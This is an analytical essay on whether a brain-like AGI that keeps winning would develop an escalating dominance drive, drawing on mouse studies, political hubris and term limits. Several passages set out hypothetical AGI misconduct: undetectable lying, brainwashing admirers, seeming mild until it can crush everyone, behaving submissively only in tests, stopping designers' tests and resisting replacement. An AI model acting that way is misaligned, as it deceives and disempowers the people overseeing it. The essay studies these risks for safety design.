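Two drives matter most to his plan. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that a friend is suffering. Approval Reward is the same mechanism when the friend is thinking about you, so it makes you want your friends, and people you admire, to think well of you. He wants both because a powerful agent with only Sympathy Reward might maximise pleasure by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward counters this by making people take pride in following norms and respecting what others want.

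He doesn't want to copy every human drive. People develop their drives in a human body and culture and at human speed, so the same drives might produce different behaviour in an AGI. He also considers some drives undesirable anywhere, such as bloodlust and status-seeking.

Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward reverse towards enemies. They become Schadenfreude Reward, which makes an enemy's suffering pleasant, and Provocation Reward, which makes a person want to pick fights. Byrnes would leave both of these out of an AGI, perhaps by fixing its settings so that it never classed anyone as an enemy. He also sees no use for a separate "drive to feel feared". He argues that an AGI without spite could still stand up to bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But he worries that an AGI lacking a major human emotion might be worse at simulating other people's feelings, which Sympathy Reward and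 Approval Reward depend on. It might need a little spite, or need it only during training.

The drive to feel feared and Provocation Reward are the closest things on his list to a dominance drive. Approval Reward is closer to a drive for prestige.

### The argument for escalation

The claim that an undefeated AGI would become ever more domineering needs five premises:

1. Programmers copy the human dominance drive into the AGI.
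2. They also copy the plasticity that strengthens the drive after a win.
3. The AGI keeps meeting contests, and wins them all.
4. Nothing inside the AGI stops the drive from growing.
5. Nothing outside the AGI stops it from acting on the drive.

Experiments on mice provide some evidence about how winning strengthens aggression, what limits it and how winners treat a rival that surrenders. The inference from mice to an AGI rests on argument alone, as do the claims about what programmers would copy, how many contests an AGI would face and what could restrain it.

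### Copying the drive without the plasticity

Programmers have little reason to deliberately give an AGI a human-like dominance drive. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that safe motivations don't have to be especially human-like. They only have to produce safe behaviour whenever the AI has an opportunity to go rogue. This would let programmers leave out the dominance drive, but the standard may become harder to meet as an AGI keeps winning, because each victory could give it new opportunities to go rogue.

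Programmers could still carelessly include the drive. Byrnes expects most people who build brain-like AGI to dismiss the danger, and thinks they might choose whatever reward function leads to the most impressive publication. That could easily be a function that rewards beating rivals.

Even if developers gave an AGI human-like dominance drives, they might not copy the plasticity that lets winning increase aggression. Aggression is instinctive in adult mice, according to Caltech, but Stagkourakis and colleagues largely cancelled the effect of winning by weakening one neural connection. An animal can therefore have the instinct without the plasticity.

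That connection leads into the hypothalamus, which Byrnes places in the brain's steering subsystem. Winning therefore changed a part of the mouse's brain that an AGI's programmers would probably write as fixed code. To copy the change, they might have to write a reward function that altered itself after every win. The connection may instead trigger attacks without making them any more rewarding, in which case the equivalent in an AGI would be a stronger reflex.

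The choice between a fixed reward for winning and one that grows with each win could make an enormous difference. Suppose a win is always worth 1. An agent that learns the value of winning will eventually estimate it at 1 and stop there, though under some other learning rules its preference for attack would keep growing. Now suppose a second agent has the same record and learns in the same way, but each win raises the reward for the next one by 2%. Its reward is 2.7 after 50 wins, 7.2 after 100 and about 20,000 after 500.

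### Running out of contests

An AGI that always wins may soon run out of challengers, which would limit how far its dominance drive escalates even if no increase ever fades. Suppose it faces 100 challenges in its first year and a fifth fewer each year after that, as people learn that resistance is useless. It will never win more than 500 contests in total, so if each win adds 0.01 to its dominance drive, the drive will rise by at most 5.

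An agent can't easily have both many contests and a perfect record. If its rivals are too weak to beat it, they have little reason to keep challenging it, and stronger rivals will probably beat it sometimes. Byrnes assumes that other groups would build their own brain-like AGIs within a year or two of the first, possibly within months, so the AGI might have serious rivals for a while. But he mostly considers a single superintelligence without an equal, which would be more likely never to lose but would have fewer contests to win.

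An AGI might get around this limit by ignoring surrender, as Caltech's repeat winners did, and continuing to attack people who had given in. It might also treat ordinary disagreements as contests. If one child wants to talk about trains and another about dinosaurs, one of them has to give way, at least for a while. As long as people want things that the AGI doesn't, it has something to win. An AGI that enjoyed winning enough might even create opponents to beat.

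### Limits inside the AGI and outside it

The brain connections that winning strengthens in mice seem to have a maximum useful strength. Programmers who copied this plasticity faithfully would also copy its limit, but they could lose the limit if they simplified the process, for example by using a rule that adds a fixed amount to the dominance drive after each win.

A limit on how strong aggression gets might not limit whom it targets. Some undefeated mice lose restraint even though their fighting is no longer getting more intense.

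A sufficiently capable AGI might be able to rewrite its own code and remove the limit, but it isn't obvious why it would want to. An agent with a dominance drive wants to win, so strengthening the drive is useful to it only if that leads to more victories. An agent that already wins everything would gain nothing. Byrnes thinks the motivations he proposes would survive self-modification if they worked at all, though he says he hasn't considered this very carefully.

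Outside restraints work only if the AGI needs something from people or has something to fear from them. In the comments on Byrnes's post, a reader suggested making AIs risk-averse, so that they would prefer a small but certain payment to gambling on a takeover. Byrnes objected that an AI might then flatter people to collect the payment, or prefer rebellion if people seemed unlikely to follow its honest advice. He also argued that payment would stop working once an AI could act freely in the world. An AI with a hundred sources of income has no particular reason to care about another $500 from its makers. Defeats that the designers arrange would likewise restrain the AGI only if it couldn't avoid them.

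### A stronger drive or weaker resistance

An agent can become more domineering without any change in its drive. Suppose an AGI faces ten groups of people. The first takes 1 unit of effort to subdue, the second takes 2, and so on up to 10. The AGI subdues a group if that group's submission is worth more to it than the effort. The table compares an AGI whose drive doubles twice with one whose drive stays the same while people's resistance halves twice.

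| | Growing drive: value of submission | Groups subdued | Fixed drive of 4: cost of subduing each group | Groups subdued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 4 | 3 | 1 to 10 | 3 |
| Later | 8 | 7 | 0.5 to 5 | 7 |
| Later still | 16 | 10 | 0.25 to 2.5 | 10 |

Both AGIs look equally domineering at every stage, but they would act differently if people regained their original ability to resist. The AGI with the fixed drive would give up seven of the ten groups, while the one with the growing drive would keep them all unless its drive faded. Programmers might also be able to check whether the reward function has changed, which nobody can do with a prime minister. That check would reveal less if the growth were in what the AGI had learned rather than in its reward function.

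Growing confidence could produce a similar pattern. If the AGI at first thinks it has a 50% chance of subduing any group, it will value a contest at half of what the group's submission is worth to it. An unbroken record of wins could raise its estimate towards 100%, but that would at most double the expected value of a contest, so confidence could explain the first doubling in the table but not the second.

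A fixed dominance drive may be no better than an escalating one for the people subject to it. Byrnes warns that a ruthless AGI that fears getting caught would wait until it had a really good plan and then crush everyone. It would seem mild for years and then suddenly become domineering, even though its drive had been strong all along. Rejecting the argument for escalation therefore doesn't show that an AGI with a dominance drive would be safe.

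### Good conduct without anyone to enforce it

Byrnes's post of 8 July 2026 includes a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist about whether Approval Reward would keep an AGI honest and helpful once it was far more powerful than people. The dialogue is more about the loss of outside restraint than the effects of winning, but both would probably apply to an AGI that never lost.

The pessimist argues that people behave well partly because someone might catch them. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could find lies that nobody could realistically detect, and then nothing would stop it from telling them. On this view, Approval Reward produces cooperation only among people of comparable power, who can shame one another. A superintelligence that wanted admiration might brainwash people into adoring it, then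 alter their brains so they could adore it even more.

This would be a terrible kind of escalation, but it wouldn't require a winner effect, because the AGI's desire for admiration could stay the same while its ability to produce admiration grew.

The optimist replies that Approval Reward also makes people proud of their virtues, whatever the consequences. Someone may care how he would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. He can't improve his standing with the cartoon character by brainwashing it, because it doesn't exist.

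The pessimist thinks such pride works only in the short term. On this view, people eventually need real experiences of winning approval and getting caught, and they start to behave badly if they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. The optimist counters that Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore, had plenty of power for 30 years "yet stayed pretty sane and humble".

One example can disprove the claim that power always corrupts, but not the claim that it usually does. Byrnes gives no evidence of Lee's humility, and his optimist concedes that Lee's power was not absolute. Lee also had to deal with colleagues, voters and foreign governments, so he had the real social contact that the pessimist considers necessary. The case may be more useful as evidence about winning, because Lee won every general election he fought as prime minister. If he did stay humble, a long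 run of victories doesn't always make a leader domineering.

The optimist also suggests that if human goodness needs occasional contact with people who could object, programmers might find the setting responsible and change it. Suppose, as in the recurrence from the beginning, that an AGI's pride in honesty keeps 90% of its strength from one year to the next, and contact with people who might catch it lying adds 1 each year. Its pride settles at 10. Without that contact, it falls to about 3.5 in ten years. If the AGI kept 100% of its pride each year, it would stay honest without any contact. But if programmers applied this setting to everything the AGI learned, the effects of its victories wouldn't fade either, and its dominance drive could ratchet up with each win.

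The pessimist doubts that any such setting would work, because of what Byrnes calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose some system labels the AGI's actions as honest or dishonest. If the AGI keeps learning from those labels, it will eventually reach unfamiliar situations where they no longer match what the designers intended. If it stops, its understanding of the world will keep changing until what it learned from them no longer means the same thing. Byrnes leans towards continued learning. With an undefeated AGI, that could go badly if the labels came from people who no longer dared to contradict it.

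The optimist's last argument draws on Byrnes's examination of his own motives. Byrnes worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind, yet he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them if he is confident that he is right. He infers that he really cares about being honest and correct, which he takes pride in even when nobody is watching. But he has never had unchecked power, so we can't learn from his introspection whether he would keep this pride if he did.

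Byrnes thinks some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but that "it's not automatic" and depends on how the pride behind them arises. A man might become a proud wine expert because people he admires love wine, or he might love wine first, come to admire people who know about it, and then take pride in being like them. Byrnes thinks an AGI that started out wanting other people's approval would probably end up with an ordinary status drive and lie to satisfy it, because seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. He would rather give it a strong dislike of confusion, which he hopes would grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. He says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but the others he can think of seem worse.

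The optimist argues that Sympathy Reward must have some strength at which it matters without overriding everything else. This helps only if the strengths stay where the programmers set them. A dominance drive that rose with each win and never fell back would undermine any such balance. Suppose the motives that restrain an AGI have a combined strength of 5, while its dominance drive starts at 1 and gains 0.1 with each win. After 41 wins, the dominance drive is stronger.

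### Is there a status drive to copy?

Byrnes thinks the desire for status explains less of human behaviour than many of his colleagues believe. In the discussion below the post, he denies that status itself could be an innate goal, because people learn concepts such as "my colleagues respect me" during their lives, and genes have no ready-made place in the brain to attach a reward to them. He thinks genes can build a cruder mechanism, Approval Reward, which responds when another person seems to have good feelings about you. In his view, this produces status-seeking, along with the desire for credit and the habit of following norms. This would explain why some people stand up for a principle even when they expect everyone to scorn them for it.

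Others hold that people learn to seek status because influence is useful. In one version, the brain's main learning system rewards empowerment, or how much a person's actions determine what happens next. Once a child understands that other people have minds, it tries to influence them, and status is a rough measure of its success. Supporters argue that the desire for empowerment, unlike hunger and thirst, is not quickly satisfied.

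If they are right, leaving status-seeking out of the reward function wouldn't keep it out of the AGI, which would discover that influence helps. But its desire to control any one person would still have a limit. Suppose it can give a person one of four orders. If the person ignores them all, the AGI's influence is zero. If the person always obeys, the AGI's choice determines which of four things happens, which is 2 bits of information. Defeating that person again adds nothing. To increase its influence, the AGI has to find more orders to give or more people to obey them. With ten obedient people, each given their own order, the total is 20 bits.

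Approval Reward might spread in a similar way. Byrnes distinguishes it from a general desire for status, and he has suggested elsewhere that admiration is most rewarding when it comes from someone who feels important to us. If a friend admires us whatever we do, we start to take her for granted and try to impress someone else. An AGI that worked like this might soon tire of the people it had brainwashed and look for new admirers. If its programmers left out this loss of interest, the brainwashed admirers would satisfy it indefinitely.

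Both accounts therefore predict that the AGI would widen the range of people it tries to influence more than it would increase the pressure on any one of them. Neither requires that winning strengthen the underlying drive. Escalation of the drive itself is more plausible if people also have an innate drive to feel feared and programmers copy that drive along with its ability to change with experience.

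Programmers might copy something like the human dominance drive into an AGI by mistake. People defer both to those they admire and to those they fear, and the behaviour can look much the same. If programmers trained an AGI to recognise approval from examples of deference, they could end up rewarding it for frightening people.

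## Can imposed defeats, term limits or rotation stop the escalation?

Defeat can make a dominant animal back down, but in mice it tends to produce submission, and sometimes something like depression, rather than moderation. Term limits shorten a leader's time in power, but several of the leaders Owen diagnosed seem to have changed long before a limit would have removed them. Advisers and groups that can resist a leader can act sooner, as soon as the behaviour starts. For an artificial agent, leaving out the process that strengthens the dominance drive looks more reliable than arranging for it to lose.

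An imposed defeat, if it works at all, lowers the drive to dominate. Term limits and rotation end a person's exposure to power. Oversight limits how a person can act on the drive but doesn't change it.

### Forcing dominant mice to lose

Fan, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural mechanism underlying depressive-like state associated with social status loss*, made top-ranked mice lose tube contests to their subordinates. They blocked the tube behind the subordinate, so that it couldn't back out and kept pushing until the top mouse gave way. After ten losses a day for four days, the top mice had fallen to the bottom of their groups of four. They pushed less and retreated more, lost more often to mice from other cages, and held a warm spot on an ice-cold floor for less time. Top mice that had walked through an empty tube just as often showed no significant change in the last two tests.

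The defeated mice also behaved as if they were depressed. They gave up sooner when placed in water and showed less preference for sugar water. Two weeks later, they still spent more time motionless in the water than mice that had not lost.

Surprise seems to have caused the depression. Other mice that had reason to expect defeat, including top mice that regularly lost to stronger rivals from other cages, lost just as often without becoming depressed. Mice also did not become depressed when a mechanical stopper, rather than a rival, forced them out. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to a negative reward prediction error, meaning that a mouse that expected to beat a subordinate got much less than it expected. The lateral habenula, a brain region that responds to disappointing events, reacted strongly to forced losses but much less to expected ones.

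The fall in rank didn't depend on the depression. When the researchers silenced the lateral habenula during the forced losses, the mice showed less depression-like behaviour but still lost rank. But activating the region made high-ranking mice retreat and lose to their former subordinates. Depression can therefore lead to further defeats, which make the depression worse. Using defeats to make an animal slightly less dominant risks starting this cycle.

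Winning could also reverse the effects of defeat. Fan and colleagues stimulated the prefrontal cortex of the mice that had lost rank during ten tube contests, which made them win. Most of them regained rank and became less depressed, but the same stimulation outside a contest had neither effect. *Astrocyte-derived dominance winning reverses chronic stress-induced depressive behaviors* (Noh, Oh and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar benefit from winning in mice that had become depressed after weeks of confinement, although the direct before-and-after comparisons were not statistically significant. A few defeats may therefore do little to restrain an animal that soon starts winning again.

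Mice used to winning may suffer most from losing. In another test by Fan and colleagues, higher-ranking mice more strongly avoided a place they associated with losing to strangers. Hailan Hu, who led the research, thinks this may show the need for "frustration education", according to Medical Xpress (2023). Choi and colleagues cite a study in which dominant mice came to avoid an aggressive mouse after it repeatedly attacked them, while subordinates were resilient. They also cite contrasting work.

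The experiment shows how to remove a mouse from the top rank, but it doesn't show that defeat would stop mice from attacking helpless males, as some did after weeks of victories. In their home cages, the deposed leaders spent more time alone and other mice chased them more, but they showed no significant change in how much they fought or chased others.

### Losing without becoming depressed

A history of losing can make a mouse less competitive without making it depressed. In *Historical loss weakens competitive behavior by remodeling ventral hippocampal dynamics*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2025) had mice repeatedly lose contests in a tube to a genetically modified strain that behaves dominantly. Each loser then competed for one food pellet against an unfamiliar mouse that had only walked through the tube alone. All the mice were hungry, and each group had 11. The previous losers held the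 pellet for less time. They tried to snatch it as often as their opponents did, but gave up sooner and retreated more often.

Losing also weakened excitatory connections in the ventral hippocampus, which is linked to the prefrontal cortex. Some neurons there responded less when a previous loser tried to snatch the pellet. Lai and colleagues report that restoring the activity of one gene there, *Grina*, gradually made the mice competitive again.

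Lai and colleagues suggest that their mice avoided depression because they lost naturally to dominant opponents, whereas Fan's mice lost to their own subordinates. If so, a long series of credible defeats might weaken the drive for dominance with less harm than a sudden humiliation. But Lai's mice weren't established winners, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary defeats can reverse the effects of a winning streak.

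Defeat may not erase those effects. Neuroscience News reports that in the experiment on striatal neurons, a dominant mouse fell in rank at home after losing to an equally ranked mouse from another cage. Removing certain neurons from the striatum abolished this loser effect but not the winner effect. Asian Scientist's *Why Your Brain Feels Losses More Deeply Than Wins* (2026) reports that the researchers think winning works through reward learning, while losing acts more like a switch that makes the animal abandon its old strategy. The recurrence at the start treated a defeat as a negative win. If the researchers are right, the lessons of earlier wins could remain in the brain after a defeat, and the animal could return to its old strategy when circumstances changed.

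### Putting dominant males together

Another way to defeat dominant animals is to make them compete with one another. Milewski, Lee and colleagues (2025, *Rapid changes in plasma corticosterone and medial amygdala transcriptome profiles*) let male CD1 mice form hierarchies in groups of four, then regrouped them with males of the same rank from other groups. All 52 new groups formed a linear hierarchy within 70 minutes. When four former leaders met, one became leader and the other three lost their position.

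This method always leaves one animal undefeated. If researchers kept regrouping the winners in fours, one leader in 64 would still be on top after three rounds, with more wins than before. The new ranks were also stable. In the 24 groups that Milewski and colleagues watched the next day, no new leader lost to any other male.

The former leaders' stress hormone levels rose whether they kept or lost their position, and returned to normal within 25 hours. Milewski and colleagues also measured gene activity in the medial amygdala, which helps regulate social behaviour. Compared with leaders that had stayed in their old groups, males that kept the top rank differed in the activity of 1,609 genes, and males that lost it differed in 1,093. Defending a position against equals may therefore change an animal at least as much as losing it.

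Males from the bottom of their old groups also fought when they met one another. They started more slowly than former leaders, but the total number of fights did not differ significantly. Their earlier defeats had restrained them mainly while stronger males were present. Similarly, a defeated leader might behave well only until the person who defeated him is gone.

### Limits on time in office

Jarrett (2009), in *Are British politicians suffering from hubris syndrome?*, reports that Owen and Davidson see the most immediate hope in political measures such as the two-term limit on American presidents, and in a climate that holds leaders accountable. Owen's *Lord Owen calls for time limits on Prime Ministers’ tenure of office* describes a bill he introduced in the House of Lords to limit prime ministers to two terms of Parliament, which would mean ten years, or eight if terms became shorter.

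Owen's own cases suggest that term limits would come too late. He dates Blair's change to the Kosovo war, about two years after Blair took office, and even an eight-year limit would not have removed Blair before the invasion of Iraq. Thatcher first showed signs of hubris syndrome about three years into her premiership. George W. Bush, the only president Owen and Davidson considered a definite case, governed under a two-term limit, but they place the high point of his condition in his first term, at his "mission accomplished" appearance. Owen also includes Neville Chamberlain, who was prime minister for only three years.

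The recurrence shows when a limit would help most. Suppose a leader's dominance drive starts at zero and each year in power adds 1 to it.

| Loop gain per year | After 4 years | After 8 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.88 | 1.99 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 3.44 | 5.70 | 8.78 |
| 1.1 | 4.64 | 11.44 | 57.27 |

An eight-year limit prevents most of the growth when the gain is 1.1, but very little when it is 0.5, because by the end of his first term the leader has already changed almost as much as he ever will. Term limits therefore work well against a ratchet or a runaway loop, but poorly against a drive that quickly reaches its setpoint. They still shorten the time a changed leader spends in power.

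American presidents' second terms are a weak test of whether winning breeds hubris, because they can go badly for other reasons. Brookings (2016) notes that nearly every second-term president has replaced his chief of staff within a year or two of re-election, and that presidents usually raise their big ideas in the first term. The Christian Science Monitor's *The arrogance of power and the case for presidential term limits* cites the objection that some second-term scandals, including Watergate, originated in the first term. It also points out that presidents almost always left after two terms by tradition before the constitution required it, so a simple comparison of presidents before and after the change is uninformative.

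A term limit may make conduct worse, because a leader who can't run again has less reason to please voters. Owen writes in *Psychiatry and politicians* that the wish for re-election often makes politicians avoid risks. To separate this effect from that of long tenure, researchers would need to compare leaders who had served equally long but differed in whether they could run again. If those in their last permitted term behaved worse, weaker accountability to voters would be a likely reason. Comparing first-term and second-term leaders who could all run again would be a better test of whether time in power changes conduct.

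Term limits have other drawbacks. American Heritage's *Why Have Our Presidents Almost Always Stumbled After Their First Four Years?* argues that a president becomes a lame duck as soon as he is re-elected, because others know when he will leave. Voters also lose the right to keep a leader they like, and the government loses an experienced one. In Gervais and Odean's model, overconfidence rises early in a career and later falls, so a badly timed limit could replace people near their peak overconfidence with novices who would go through the same rise.

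The leaders most attached to power also have the most reason to evade term limits. Vladimir Putin reached Russia's limit of two consecutive presidential terms in 2008, became prime minister, and returned as president in 2012. Constitutional changes in 2020 allowed him to run again. Rotation between posts has the same weakness, since a leader may keep his influence after changing his title.

### Advisers who can contradict a leader

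Franklin Roosevelt won four presidential elections and served for 12 years, longer than any other American president. Owen (2014), in *Historic 'toe-holders' and time limits*, considers him hubristic, as many politicians are, but thinks he never developed hubris syndrome because he encouraged some people to disagree with him. If Owen is right, neither long tenure nor repeated victory is enough to cause it.

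In an interview with The Conversation, Owen credits Roosevelt's adviser Louis Howe with the word "toe-holder" for someone who works with a leader and holds him back. Owen says his wife and his assistant of 30 years do this for him. Whitelaw may have done it for Thatcher.

Roosevelt's case is less clear than Owen's explanation suggests. Howe died in April 1936. In February 1937, three months after a landslide victory, Roosevelt proposed adding justices to the Supreme Court, which had struck down parts of his programme, and Congress refused. His victory, Howe's absence or frustration with the court could each explain the proposal. Unlike an adviser, Congress could block it whatever his motive.

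Owen observes that personality changes often emerge so slowly that the people closest to a leader, including advisers, miss them. A leader can also usually dismiss an adviser who criticizes him. A banker told Owen that anyone who had argued before the financial crisis that his bank was on the wrong course would have lost his job. Owen therefore also looks to independent directors, who can sack an executive, and to mentoring for people who show early signs of hubris.

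Some leaders may restrain themselves. Owen thinks people who stay modest and open to criticism, or have a sense of humour, are less likely to develop hubris syndrome. But one symptom of the syndrome is contempt for others, which is nearly the opposite of openness to criticism, so a leader's lack of openness might be an early sign of hubris instead of a cause.

### Ridicule, refusal and coalitions

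Small societies can restrain people who try to dominate without waiting for a term to end. Drawing on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm and others, Zeng and colleagues describe how contemporary hunter-gatherers criticize and ridicule people who use force or violate others' autonomy, and may go on to ostracize or even execute them. The group also watches for early signs, such as giving orders or taking too large a share of food.

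Acting early matters most if the loop gain is above one, meaning that each round of escalation produces a larger one. Ridicule also takes less effort and risk than a fight, and the group can repeat it whenever the behaviour returns.

Language lets weaker people plan together, and weapons such as poisoned arrows let them kill a stronger man at less risk. Social ties with neighbouring groups make it easier to leave rather than give in to someone's demands. Zeng and colleagues use the term "levelling coalition" for an alliance that reduces the advantages of high rank without changing who ranks highest. Such coalitions are more likely when dominance brings smaller benefits and when people lose little by joining.

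It is unclear whether this treatment lowers the desire to dominate or teaches people to hide it. Zeng and colleagues argue that dominance still affects influence and reproductive success in many societies, and that social rules led people to use coercion more subtly. Their argument fits better with people restraining their behaviour than with people losing the desire to dominate.

### What would count as a defeat for an artificial agent?

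A defeat changes an artificial agent only if its learning process counts it as a defeat. If an agent earns a point for every opponent it eliminates, whether or not it wins the game, its designers could make it lose every game without giving it any reason to attack less. Even a reward of zero for losing may leave its preference for attack unchanged, as in the earlier policy-gradient example.

An agent may also learn little from defeats it expects. Suppose it learns the value of attacking from its prediction errors, with a win worth 1 and a loss worth 0. If its designers make it lose one contest in ten, its estimate settles at about 0.9. Each loss then produces an error of −0.9, which cancels the errors of 0.1 from the nine wins. The agent has learned that it sometimes loses, but it still expects to gain by attacking. If each win instead raises its dominance drive by 1, each loss would have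 to lower the drive by 9 to keep it level.

A capable agent might also recognise that its designers had staged the defeat. Fan's mice faced rigged contests too, but presumably didn't understand why their subordinates had become more persistent. An agent that did understand could conclude that it loses only when its designers interfere. It might then behave submissively in tests and as before everywhere else, just as Leimar and Bshary's simulated animals could learn different things about different opponents.

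Even an agent that experienced the defeat as real could learn the wrong lesson. The mice studied by Fan and colleagues came to avoid the place they associated with losing. An agent that disliked losing might likewise try to avoid the tests, or stop its designers from running them. It might also become less willing to attempt difficult tasks, which would be closer to the harm found in those mice than to moderation.

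### Fixed rewards, fading and replacement

Leaving out the plasticity would avoid most of these problems, though a drive that never escalates can still be dangerous. The reward for winning would stay the same however often the agent won, so the designers wouldn't have to deceive the agent or judge how much defeat it needed.

Designers could also keep the plasticity but make its effects fade. If the drive loses a tenth of its strength each day, and one win a day adds 1, it settles at 10. But an artificial agent might compete much more often than a mouse or a politician. With ten wins a day and the same daily fading, the drive would settle at about 95. Designers could avoid this by making a tenth of the drive fade after each contest instead of each day. A pause alone might not help, since winning mice were more aggressive after two weeks without a fight.

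Designers could also periodically replace the agent with a fresh copy of the original, which would be a stricter version of a term limit. A new president may arrive with hubristic traits, whereas the copy would begin with the same drive its designers had tested. But replacement would discard anything useful the old agent had learned.

If designers let the new agent learn from the old one's experience so that it isn't lost, they might also pass on some of the old agent's drive. Suppose each agent's drive rises by 10 while it serves. If every replacement starts from zero, the drive never exceeds 10. If each one inherits 80% of its predecessor's final drive, the first three agents finish at 10, 18 and 24.4, and later ones approach 50.

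Replacement also wouldn't restore people's ability to resist. An agent that replaced a domineering one might find everyone already obedient, and could dominate them with a much weaker drive. An agent that knew its designers would replace it might also try to prevent this, as some leaders do when their terms are about to end. Designers can leave out the plasticity before the agent exists, which gives it less to object to.
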